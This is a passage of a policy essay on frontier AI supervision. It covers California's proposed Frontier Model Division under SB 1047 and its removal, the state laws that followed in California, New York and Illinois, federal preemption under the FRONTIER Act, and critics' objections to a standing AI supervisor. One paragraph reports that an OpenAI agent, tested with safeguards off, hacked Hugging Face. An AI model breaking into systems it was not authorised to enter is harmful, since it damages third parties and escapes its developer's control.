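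Rotating examiners every three years would prevent them from spending their whole careers with one company, but it would be too slow to prevent capture on its own. In a 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one employee said that capture had set in within three weeks of starting work inside a bank. Rotation would need to be combined with a faster check, such as a colleague at headquarters who reads the same evidence without meeting the company and could challenge the examiner's conclusions within days. Rotation would also conflict with a broad cooling-off rule, since an examiner who had supervised every developer might be unable to work for any of them afterwards. Applying the rule only to developers the examiner had supervised in the last year would avoid this.

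Public reporting would make capture easier to detect. S. 5616 requires yearly statistics on the number of reviews and their outcomes. But if the office reported 40 reviews and no prohibitions, outsiders could not tell whether the models were safe or the officials too lenient. Publishing the reasons for decisions, including the reasons staff gave for disagreeing, would help more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for employees to dispute a safety decision, and an AI supervisor could publish a redacted summary of each such dispute. The law should also set deadlines for publication, because CAISI was able to stop publishing without publicly explaining why.

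Having several overseers is the strongest remedy for capture, provided companies can't choose among them. Savings banks could choose their regulator, which put pressure on regulators to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opted in sue a developer for breaking the Act's rules on reporting and evaluation. Since the president cannot fire them, they could bring a case that an administration friendly to the developer had ignored.

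But the bill gives federal officials an easy way to stop them. A state could not sue a developer while the U.S. Attorney General was suing it for the same violation, and a federal lawsuit would also pause any pending state case. The pause would end only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding ruling on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect Cobalt could file a weak lawsuit and settle it for a small sum, with a judgment that ended the matter. Congress could let the states object to the settlement before a judge approved it, or continue their own case if the federal one made no progress within six months.

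## California's Frontier Model Division and later state offices

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Until August, the bill proposed a state supervisor called the Frontier Model Division, which would have collected safety filings from developers and written guidance for them.

### The Division in the first drafts

The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) put the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer projects. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations, so a developer could not escape the law by finding a more efficient training method.

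Before training a covered model, a developer would have to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability," such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If it could, it would send the Division its reasons, certified under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't, it could usually still train the model, but would need strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. The developer would send the Division a copy of the protocol and an annual certification signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

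To certify a model before training, a company had to swear to the model's abilities before it existed. The company could rely on a comparison with an already certified model if the new one would be no more capable. That would have helped Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, certify a smaller version of an existing model, but not its next flagship. A developer that made an honest mistake had to report it within 30 days after training and stop running the model until it met the other requirements.

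Under this version, developers that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability would have had to "implement all covered guidance," which included the Division's. The Division would also have published summaries of the certifications and anonymized incident reports. Developers would have had to file incident reports within 72 hours. The Division would have accredited private assessors for three years at a time and advised on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency.

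The Frontier Model Division could have charged developers fees, including one for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. For example, if the Division cost $5 million a year to run and received ten certifications, it might have charged $500,000 for each. But the fees would have gone into a state fund that the Division could use only after the Legislature appropriated the money, so legislators could have withheld funding while developers kept paying.

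The Division could not refuse a certification, inspect a company or order it to do anything. It could demand certain customer records from data center operators, but it had no similar power over developers. If it suspected a violation, it could advise the state attorney general, who could sue.

### Changes in the Assembly

The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. For a hearing on June 18, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed moving the Division to the Government Operations Agency and putting it under a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three of the Board's five members. The committee also dropped the exemption for developers that had ruled out a hazardous capability. Every developer of a covered model would need a safety protocol and would have to certify each year that it had complied with the law.

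In its analysis, the committee correctly denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime." Under the July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers had up to 30 days after a model's release to submit the first certification, so the Division might not have read it until customers were already using the model.

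Under that text, the Division would update the compute threshold by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and could raise or lower it. However, the bill now also covered a model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, and the Division couldn't change that condition. The Division could therefore exempt models more easily than it could add them. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million and cloud prices then halved. A developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the law covered its model, even if the Division had lowered the compute threshold.

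The Division's guidance also became weaker, since developers now only had to "consider" it. The Division lost the power to accredit auditors and would instead publish advice on conducting audits. It could still have influenced court cases by proposing jury instructions on how to judge a developer's safety protocol.

### The August amendments

On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that eliminated the Division. This left the Board of Frontier Models, which had been in the bill since June as the Division's supervisor, as the only new oversight body. The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, gave the Board nine members. The Government Operations Agency would write regulations and guidance, which could take effect only with the Board's approval.

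| Task | July 3 text | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive safety protocols | Division, in full | Attorney general, redacted, with the full text on request |
| Receive yearly statements of compliance | Division, under penalty of perjury | Attorney general, with no perjury clause |
| Receive incident reports within 72 hours | Division | Attorney general |
| Update the compute thresholds | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
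| Write safety guidance | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Set rules for outside audits | Division, advice only; audits from 2028 | Government Operations Agency, binding rules; audits from 2026 |
| Obtain data centers' customer records | Division or attorney general | Attorney general |
| Publish summaries of certifications and incidents | Division | Nobody |
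| Advise on AI emergencies | Division and a committee | Nobody |
| Propose jury instructions | Division | Nobody |
| Charge developers fees | Division | Nobody |

The final text would have given the public access to more of the companies' own documents by requiring developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports. But it did not require any state office to read the yearly statements and report on their contents. The attorney general's lawyers could have requested a full protocol, but without technical staff they might not have known which one to request.

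The final text narrowed the penalties but made injunctions available in more cases. Under the July text, any violation from 2026 on could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and a later violation up to 30 percent. If Cobalt had spent $200 million on compute, it could have owed up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for the next. The final text limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It also dropped a rule that had limited injunctions to models that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk, so a judge could have ordered Cobalt to follow its protocol before anything went wrong.

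The final text also barred Board members from holding a financial interest in any company the Board regulated. It still reserved one seat for a member of the AI industry, who would probably have had to come from a company that didn't train covered models. All nine members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so the Board's independence would have depended heavily on the governor and legislative leaders.

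### Why Wiener removed the Division

Anthropic (2024) had asked for the change in a letter of July 23 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. The company objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state could sue over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices for preventing a catastrophe. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and first applying it to a product had revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic said that a new agency with a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things or follow a political agenda.

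Anthropic wanted developers to choose the content of their own protocols and publish them. The state could punish a company for lying about its protocol, but would otherwise mostly wait until a catastrophe happened. If a poor protocol had contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability. In Anthropic's view, this would make the Division unnecessary, and the Government Operations Agency would only need the power to raise the compute and cost thresholds.

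The argument about best practices was strong in 2024, when an agency would have had little evidence for detailed rules. It was a weaker reason to abolish the Division entirely, because an office could have read filings, compared companies and published what it learned without prescribing anything. Anthropic would also have been one of the companies the Division oversaw.

Liability has its own weakness, since the threat of a lawsuit can make a company worth $50 billion answer for at most a twentieth of a $1 trillion disaster. In a LessWrong discussion of the letter, a commenter thought much depended on whether smaller catastrophes, which a developer could pay for, would come before a much larger one. Developers and their insurers would at least get a warning from the smaller ones.

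Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account and that innovation and safety were not "mutually exclusive," according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). His side also wanted to reassure smaller developers, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on the campaign's website emphasized that no agency could change a new minimum cost for fine-tuning, which the final text set at $10 million.

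Wiener rejected some of Anthropic's other requests. The company had wanted 15 days to report incidents, but the deadline stayed at 72 hours. The final bill let officials lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, and kept the requirement that data center operators check their customers.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the new bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but wasn't certain. It still worried that some of the Division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency, which could now write binding rules for auditors, and that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. In the letter, which Dario Amodei signed, Anthropic also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Amodei's support in 2026 for a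 federal agency that could block releases fits that timetable.

Ari Kagan, a cosponsor of the bill and cofounder of the AI company Momentum, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass. The amendments that removed the Division did not win over every opponent. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

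### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–15, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. OpenAI, Google, Meta and eight of California's members of Congress opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wrote that any law should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and keep pace with the technology.

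The objection about small models was reasonable, especially because officials could not have lowered the $100 million cost condition. The objection about high-risk settings was weaker, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon won't disclose the high-risk use. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for developers as well as users.

Newsom mentioned the Board but didn't cite its existence as a reason for the veto. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a state office for frontier AI was politically impossible.

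### California's reports to an emergency agency

Newsom convened a group of AI experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented the bill as carrying out the group's recommendations. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it sets no particular standards for the framework's content.

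SB 53 gave duties to existing state offices instead of creating a new supervisor. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also responds to wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Beginning in 2027, the office publishes anonymized information about incidents each year, a job once proposed for the Division. It cannot set safety standards or change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to coverage, but the Legislature has to make them.

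The incident reporting requirements are also narrower than those in SB 1047. Suppose a thief copies Cobalt's weights but hasn't used them yet. SB 1047 would have required Cobalt to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. FPF points out that the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws generally require actual harm, such as an injury. Cobalt might not have to report the theft to any of the three states until it led to such harm.

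### The offices in New York and Illinois

New York came closer to recreating the Division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must file information about their ownership and business with the state and keep it current, and the Act allows officials to write rules. The department sends examiners into banks, but the Act relies on filings and reports to oversee AI developers.

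Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, has a similar filing requirement and adds independent audits of large developers. The state does not license the auditors, so officials cannot remove a lenient one from the market as they could under the FRONTIER Act.

| Power or duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
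| Ownership and business filings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| License, right of entry or power to hold a release | No | No | No |

All three states can take a company to court for breaking the law, but their offices would rely mostly on what developers tell them. New York's office has the best chance of becoming a real supervisor because it is a permanent part of a department that knows how to supervise companies, and because it can make its requirements more specific without a new statute. It would still need the power to demand records and enough technical staff to understand them.

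The laws may achieve more together than alone. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait 15 days before telling California. An audit for Illinois could also reveal a weakness that affects customers everywhere. Other states have moved more slowly. Virginia's legislators considered licensing private evaluators but settled for a study, according to FPF.

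Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. Fiefia later unseated a state senator and will join the senate.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress could undo much of this work through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is much narrower, but it has no end date.

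According to Rep. Trahan's office, section 9 of the July 2026 text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The office's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate companies and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

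California's emergency office would probably stop receiving compulsory incident reports, and Illinois could no longer require its audits. New York's office might remain but have very little to do. Federal law would replace some of what the states lost and improve on it in places, for example by requiring developers to report stolen weights even before the theft had harmed anyone. State attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the federal Act but couldn't add their own requirements.

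Licensing isn't one of the clause's three areas, so a state might argue that it could still require a license to release a model, even though it could no longer require a safety report, which is a weaker measure. A developer would reply that a license based on audits and disclosures was preempted, or that it conflicted with the federal system as a whole. The courts would have to decide, and until then, a state might hesitate to fund an office that a judge could shut down.

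Whistleblower protections aren't among the three areas either. California and Illinois require frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. Those rules have a good chance of surviving.

Developers have a fair complaint about duplication. A company that operates nationally might have to report one incident to several governments, using different forms and definitions. It would also struggle to design a single training run that satisfies conflicting state rules. But three similar reporting laws are a modest burden for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. SB 53 already lets California's emergency office reduce that burden by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

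Timing is a bigger problem. If preemption began immediately, a developer might stop filing with the states months before the federal government was ready to receive its reports. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until the matching federal one took effect.

Representative Trahan's November revisions and the SAFE AI Act outline from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would both let stronger state laws stand. A state could demand more of developers than federal law does, but could not excuse them from the federal minimum. If federal law required an incident report within 72 hours, for example, New York could require one within 48, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

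A floor would also keep state officials involved if a president let the federal supervisor become inactive. But its drafters would have to define "stronger," because a state law can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, while its whistleblower rules are stronger than any in the July text. Comparing the laws provision by provision would let California keep its whistleblower rules while developers followed the shorter federal deadline.

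## Objections to any standing supervisor, and the replies

Some critics would oppose a supervisor in Sacramento, Washington or anywhere else. Most of them think it would do more harm than good, whatever its design. A smaller group thinks it would give official approval to work that should stop.

### Whether supervision protects the largest companies

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an American Enterprise Institute article, that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of a government review more easily than a startup can. Lyons also expects licensing to make products more alike, because every company would have to build to the same requirements. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has campaigned hard on this point, and it has an interest because it invests in AI startups. Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, accused the big technology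 companies of using Senate forums to push for licensing that would largely shut out competitors.

In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Collin McCune and Matt Perault of the firm's policy staff define licensing broadly enough to include any rule that a model must reach a certain test score before release. They are wary even of voluntary certification if it brings protection from lawsuits, since a startup that couldn't afford the certificate would lack that protection.

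The available estimates are rough, but they suggest that compliance takes a smaller share of the investment in larger models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The group, which favored strict rules, assumed that each model would require five extra employees for three months, plus outside evaluations and documentation. Compliance would cost about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34 percent of the investment in it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent. Critics are right that such costs weigh more on small developers, which is a good reason to exempt them.

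Most of the American compliance figures come from a critic, Rinehart. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected the rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low, and the head of a payments company put the annual cost at up to $815,500. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart used several language models to estimate the work required by an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year.

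To become a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. The table compares that budget with the estimates, priced at $400 an hour, close to the market rate Rinehart cites for a contract engineer. The last row assumes a company keeps spending at the same rate while it waits for approval.

| Burden | Cost | Share of a $333 million budget |
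| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce's estimate, 333 hours | $133,000 | 0.04% |
| Highest estimate from the payments executive | $815,500 | 0.24% |
| Highest estimate for the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours | $1.1 million | 0.34% |
| A 94-day wait before release | $86 million | 26% |

Even if the paperwork estimates are ten times too low, the reports would cost such a company less than 4 percent of its AI budget. Waiting for a review is much more expensive. An established company can keep selling its older models in the meantime, but a newcomer with a single model earns nothing. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by putting a developer's first model at the front of the queue.

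The cost of computing power will keep most newcomers out with or without a supervisor. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a training program at the 2026 frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and some projections for late 2027 reach $1 billion to $3 billion per model. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that companies below the frontier would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act.

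McCune's more serious worry is that the ten biggest labs would write tests that suit themselves. He and Perault would prefer several government benchmarks that startups could run cheaply, with buyers deciding which results to trust. That would work for a hospital choosing software. But if developers had to pass a test before release, they would choose the easiest one. It would be better for the government to write the test and help new companies pay to run it.

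### Regulating harmful uses instead

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wants the law to treat AI as it treats computers. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one can go to prison. He argues that a killer faces a murder charge whatever the weapon, and that legislators don't respond to a hammer attack by regulating how hammers are made. He would enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* adds that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. The trouble with compute thresholds supports the claim that such rules soon go out of date.

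Rules on how AI is used also have costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can deter businesses from adopting AI, which hurts developers too. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that they could spread an undue burden across the economy. But these criticisms apply mainly to laws that require employers to write assessments. Perault dislikes such paperwork and would mostly punish harmful conduct instead.

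His approach works less well for a model that has no outside users. One example is the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the agent ran on two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Federal computer crime law generally punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and no customer had misused the models, so a prosecutor might have no one to charge. A supervisor could have asked OpenAI before the test how it planned to contain the agent.

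Rinehart suggests that the danger with weapons comes from access to the materials, not from AI. Controls on dangerous chemicals and on companies that make DNA to order are worth having, since they work whichever model a criminal consults. But a hacker needs only a computer and a target, so there is no comparable material to control.

The gap between the two sides has narrowed. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* accepts that a federal office could test whether models can help with biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control. Because such tests examine a model before anyone has misused it, they are hard to describe as regulating use alone. The two sides still disagree about whether the office should be able to demand access to a model and act on what it finds.

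### Relying on lawsuits and insurance

Lyons would rather rely on companies' own incentives, reinforced by lawsuits. He notes that Anthropic found the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in its own tests and initially withheld it from the public without a government order. He expects court cases to show over time which designs and safeguards lead to injuries, so that practitioners can develop standards from experience. ARI trusts the companies less, and says that all three leading companies have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years.

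A lawsuit works best when the victim knows whom to sue. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. If the attacker had been a criminal using a downloaded model, there might never have been a defendant who could pay damages.

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can lose only what it is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. A precaution that eliminated the risk for $2 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them.

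In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making companies pay for a catastrophe in advance, while they still have money. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. If a company could expect 100 smaller accidents for every $1 trillion disaster, each accident would need to carry $10 billion in punitive damages, which a large developer might be able to afford. But since 2003 the Supreme Court has generally limited punitive damages to less than ten times the victim's actual loss, so a $10 million accident would usually bring less than $100 million. Weil's plan would need a change in the law, and someone would still have to estimate the probability of the disaster.

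Compulsory insurance would help if insurers checked their clients' precautions. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, which would cover less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion loss. Congress never treated nuclear insurance as a replacement for inspectors. An AI insurer would also want the same tests and records as a supervisor, and though it could raise the premium or cancel the policy, it couldn't order a developer to stop.

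The two approaches may work better together, though their supporters disagree about the terms. Ball has proposed protecting certified developers from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He would keep developers liable when a model escapes their control or when their own internal use of it injures others, as *Liability for misuse of models* explains. ARI opposes any immunity for companies that follow federal rules. Its position seems safer while nobody knows whether those rules are adequate, because a company would still have a reason to fix a danger the regulator had missed.

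### Foreign models and downloadable weights

One objection is that an American official cannot inspect a lab in Beijing, and a criminal can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) make the commercial version of this objection in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They expect startups and researchers around the world to build on open models, which are cheap and easy to modify. If American rules discouraged companies from publishing such models, more of the world might build on Chinese ones.

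Open models catch up quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

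A supervisor that discovered a dangerous ability at the frontier could therefore expect perhaps three to seven months before anyone could download a model with that ability. That is enough time to repair a good deal of software, but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Anthropic gave companies such as Amazon and Google early access to Mythos so that they could strengthen their defenses, and a supervisor could extend similar help to hospitals and water utilities.

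A slow review could use up the lead that American models have over Chinese ones. If officials kept an American model off the market for 94 days, a Chinese model with the same abilities might appear in the week they approved it. But holding back the American model could also delay its imitators, because they can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. Nobody knows how much of their progress depends on this copying. Officials who could see models inside a company would have more warning than the published gaps suggest, because those gaps are measured from public release.

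A supervisor would not need to treat every open model alike. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes openness as a spectrum. A company might publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, or give the weights only to approved researchers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for openness by default even at the frontier, but observes that the risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood. That suggests letting developers freely publish models no more capable than those already available, and placing holds only on the few that are more capable.

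The United States has some influence over foreign developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only companies that submit to oversight should receive the most advanced chips. This could persuade a developer in an allied country, but it would have less effect on a Chinese company that already faces export controls and can buy chips at home. Still, foreign competition is no reason to ignore accidents at American companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by an agent from San Francisco.

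### Whether officials could keep up

Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want some regulation, write that the government lacks technical expertise. Speed has become a bigger problem since their 2025 paper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, published the same month, assumed that frontier companies would do a major training run only once or twice a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026, then GPT-6 Astra, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

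If six developers each released a model every 60 days, the average number under review would be six times the length of a review in days, divided by 60. Senator Warner's 21 days would mean about two models under review at any time, and his later bill's 45 days would mean four or five. The 94 days possible under S. 5616 would mean more than nine, and each developer would often finish a new model before officials had cleared its last one. An office could manage this workload only by concentrating on what had changed since the previous version.

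Britain offers the best evidence that a government can find skilled testers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute had built a test that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never passed. That result was out of date within months, so officials would need to keep building new tests.

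The American record in 2026 is worse. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. The Commerce Department restricted the model days after its launch. Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report. If Anthropic's account is right, one part of the government approved the model and another overruled it without publishing a technical reason.

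The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration for gutting the agencies that would do this work. The June executive order did call for more cybersecurity hiring, as Lawfare notes, but people who defend federal networks don't necessarily know how to test a frontier model. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. Britain's results suggest the money would be well spent, provided CAISI could publish its findings.

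American officials have done good work on digital incidents before. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created in 2022 and modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. In 2024, the board traced the causes of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Its staff were skilled, but it had no power to demand documents and no statute established it. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was investigating a Chinese breach of telephone companies.

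### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use the newest models before an election. Because the framework for early access is secret, voters might never find out. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which his family has invested. Londoño sees a similar danger in any agency that can approve models, and thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high when the product can create political and artistic expression.

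This is the hardest practical objection to answer, but it also applies to the present arrangement. The Center for American Progress describes a long fight in which the Defense Department has tried, without any AI supervisor, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Londoño thinks formal approval is a bad system, but he finds the White House's improvised one worse in some respects, because under an established process officials have to give reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators.

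Public criteria and judges can prevent the most obvious abuses, but they do less to stop an official from quietly taking longer over one company's paperwork or asking it for more documents. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered claims that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, had pressured insurers to drop the National Rifle Association because of its politics. The Court unanimously held that such pressure would violate the First Amendment. The alleged pressure began in 2017 and 2018, and in 2025 an appeals court ruled that the official was immune from paying damages.

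Congress could make this kind of favoritism easier to see by requiring the supervisor to publish how many days it spent on each review and how many document demands it sent to each company. If one developer waited an average of 80 days and its competitors 25, reporters and judges would know to ask why. A public list of the organizations that receive models early would directly address the election example.

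An administration can also help a company by doing nothing, as the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows. Creating a supervisor by statute would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still leave it without staff.

### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring a license to publish one could act as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts very rarely allow prior restraints. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before theaters could show them. The Court held that the censor had to act quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove its case there. A lengthy review inside the Commerce Department could fail that test.

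Several courts have treated computer code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government classed as a weapon for export purposes. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judges limited their decision to source code, which programmers can read. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected.

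In the other important case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York ruled against a website publisher who had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but it let the government restrict what the program did, as long as the restriction was not aimed at the program's ideas and did not burden much more speech than necessary. Model weights seem closer to Corley's program than to a political essay, because they are billions of numbers that no person reads for their meaning, and they matter because of what a computer can do with them.

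Whether a chatbot's answers count as speech is a separate question that the Supreme Court has not decided. Developers can argue that during training they shape the opinions a model's answers contain, much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court protected social media companies' choices about what to display. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

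Requiring companies to publish information also carries legal risk. The a16z roadmap warns that a disclosure rule may be unconstitutional if the information isn't factual, is controversial, or is unduly burdensome to provide. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism. A statement about who can access a model's weights is more factual than a company's opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe.

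The table gives a rough idea of how vulnerable each power would be. The ratings are predictions, since no appeals court has ruled on a law like these.

| Power | Risk under the First Amendment | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security rules for model weights | Low | They regulate conduct, not expression |
| Limits on internal use | Low | The company isn't trying to publish anything |
| Confidential incident reports | Low to moderate | They are factual, and the public doesn't see them |
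| Published risk assessments | Moderate | They may require opinions on a disputed subject |
| A hold on a chatbot that runs on the company's servers | Moderate | It limits a tool that people use to speak and learn |
| A hold on publishing weights | Moderate to high | It most closely resembles the encryption case |
| Conditions on a model's political views | Very high | They target ideas directly |

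The First Amendment is therefore a reason to design a licensing law carefully, but it does not prevent most supervision. A law that let officials block a model only for specified dangers, with a quick decision by a judge, would be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that had officials decide whether a model was good for society.

The FRONTIER Act has a related flaw. As *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, the Act does not make its preemption of state law depend on its reporting requirements. If a court struck down those requirements, it might leave the rest of the Act, including the preemption, in force. Developers would then have no federal duty to disclose anything, and states could not impose one. Adding a sentence that ends the preemption if the requirements are struck down would fix this.

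### Approval of work that some want stopped

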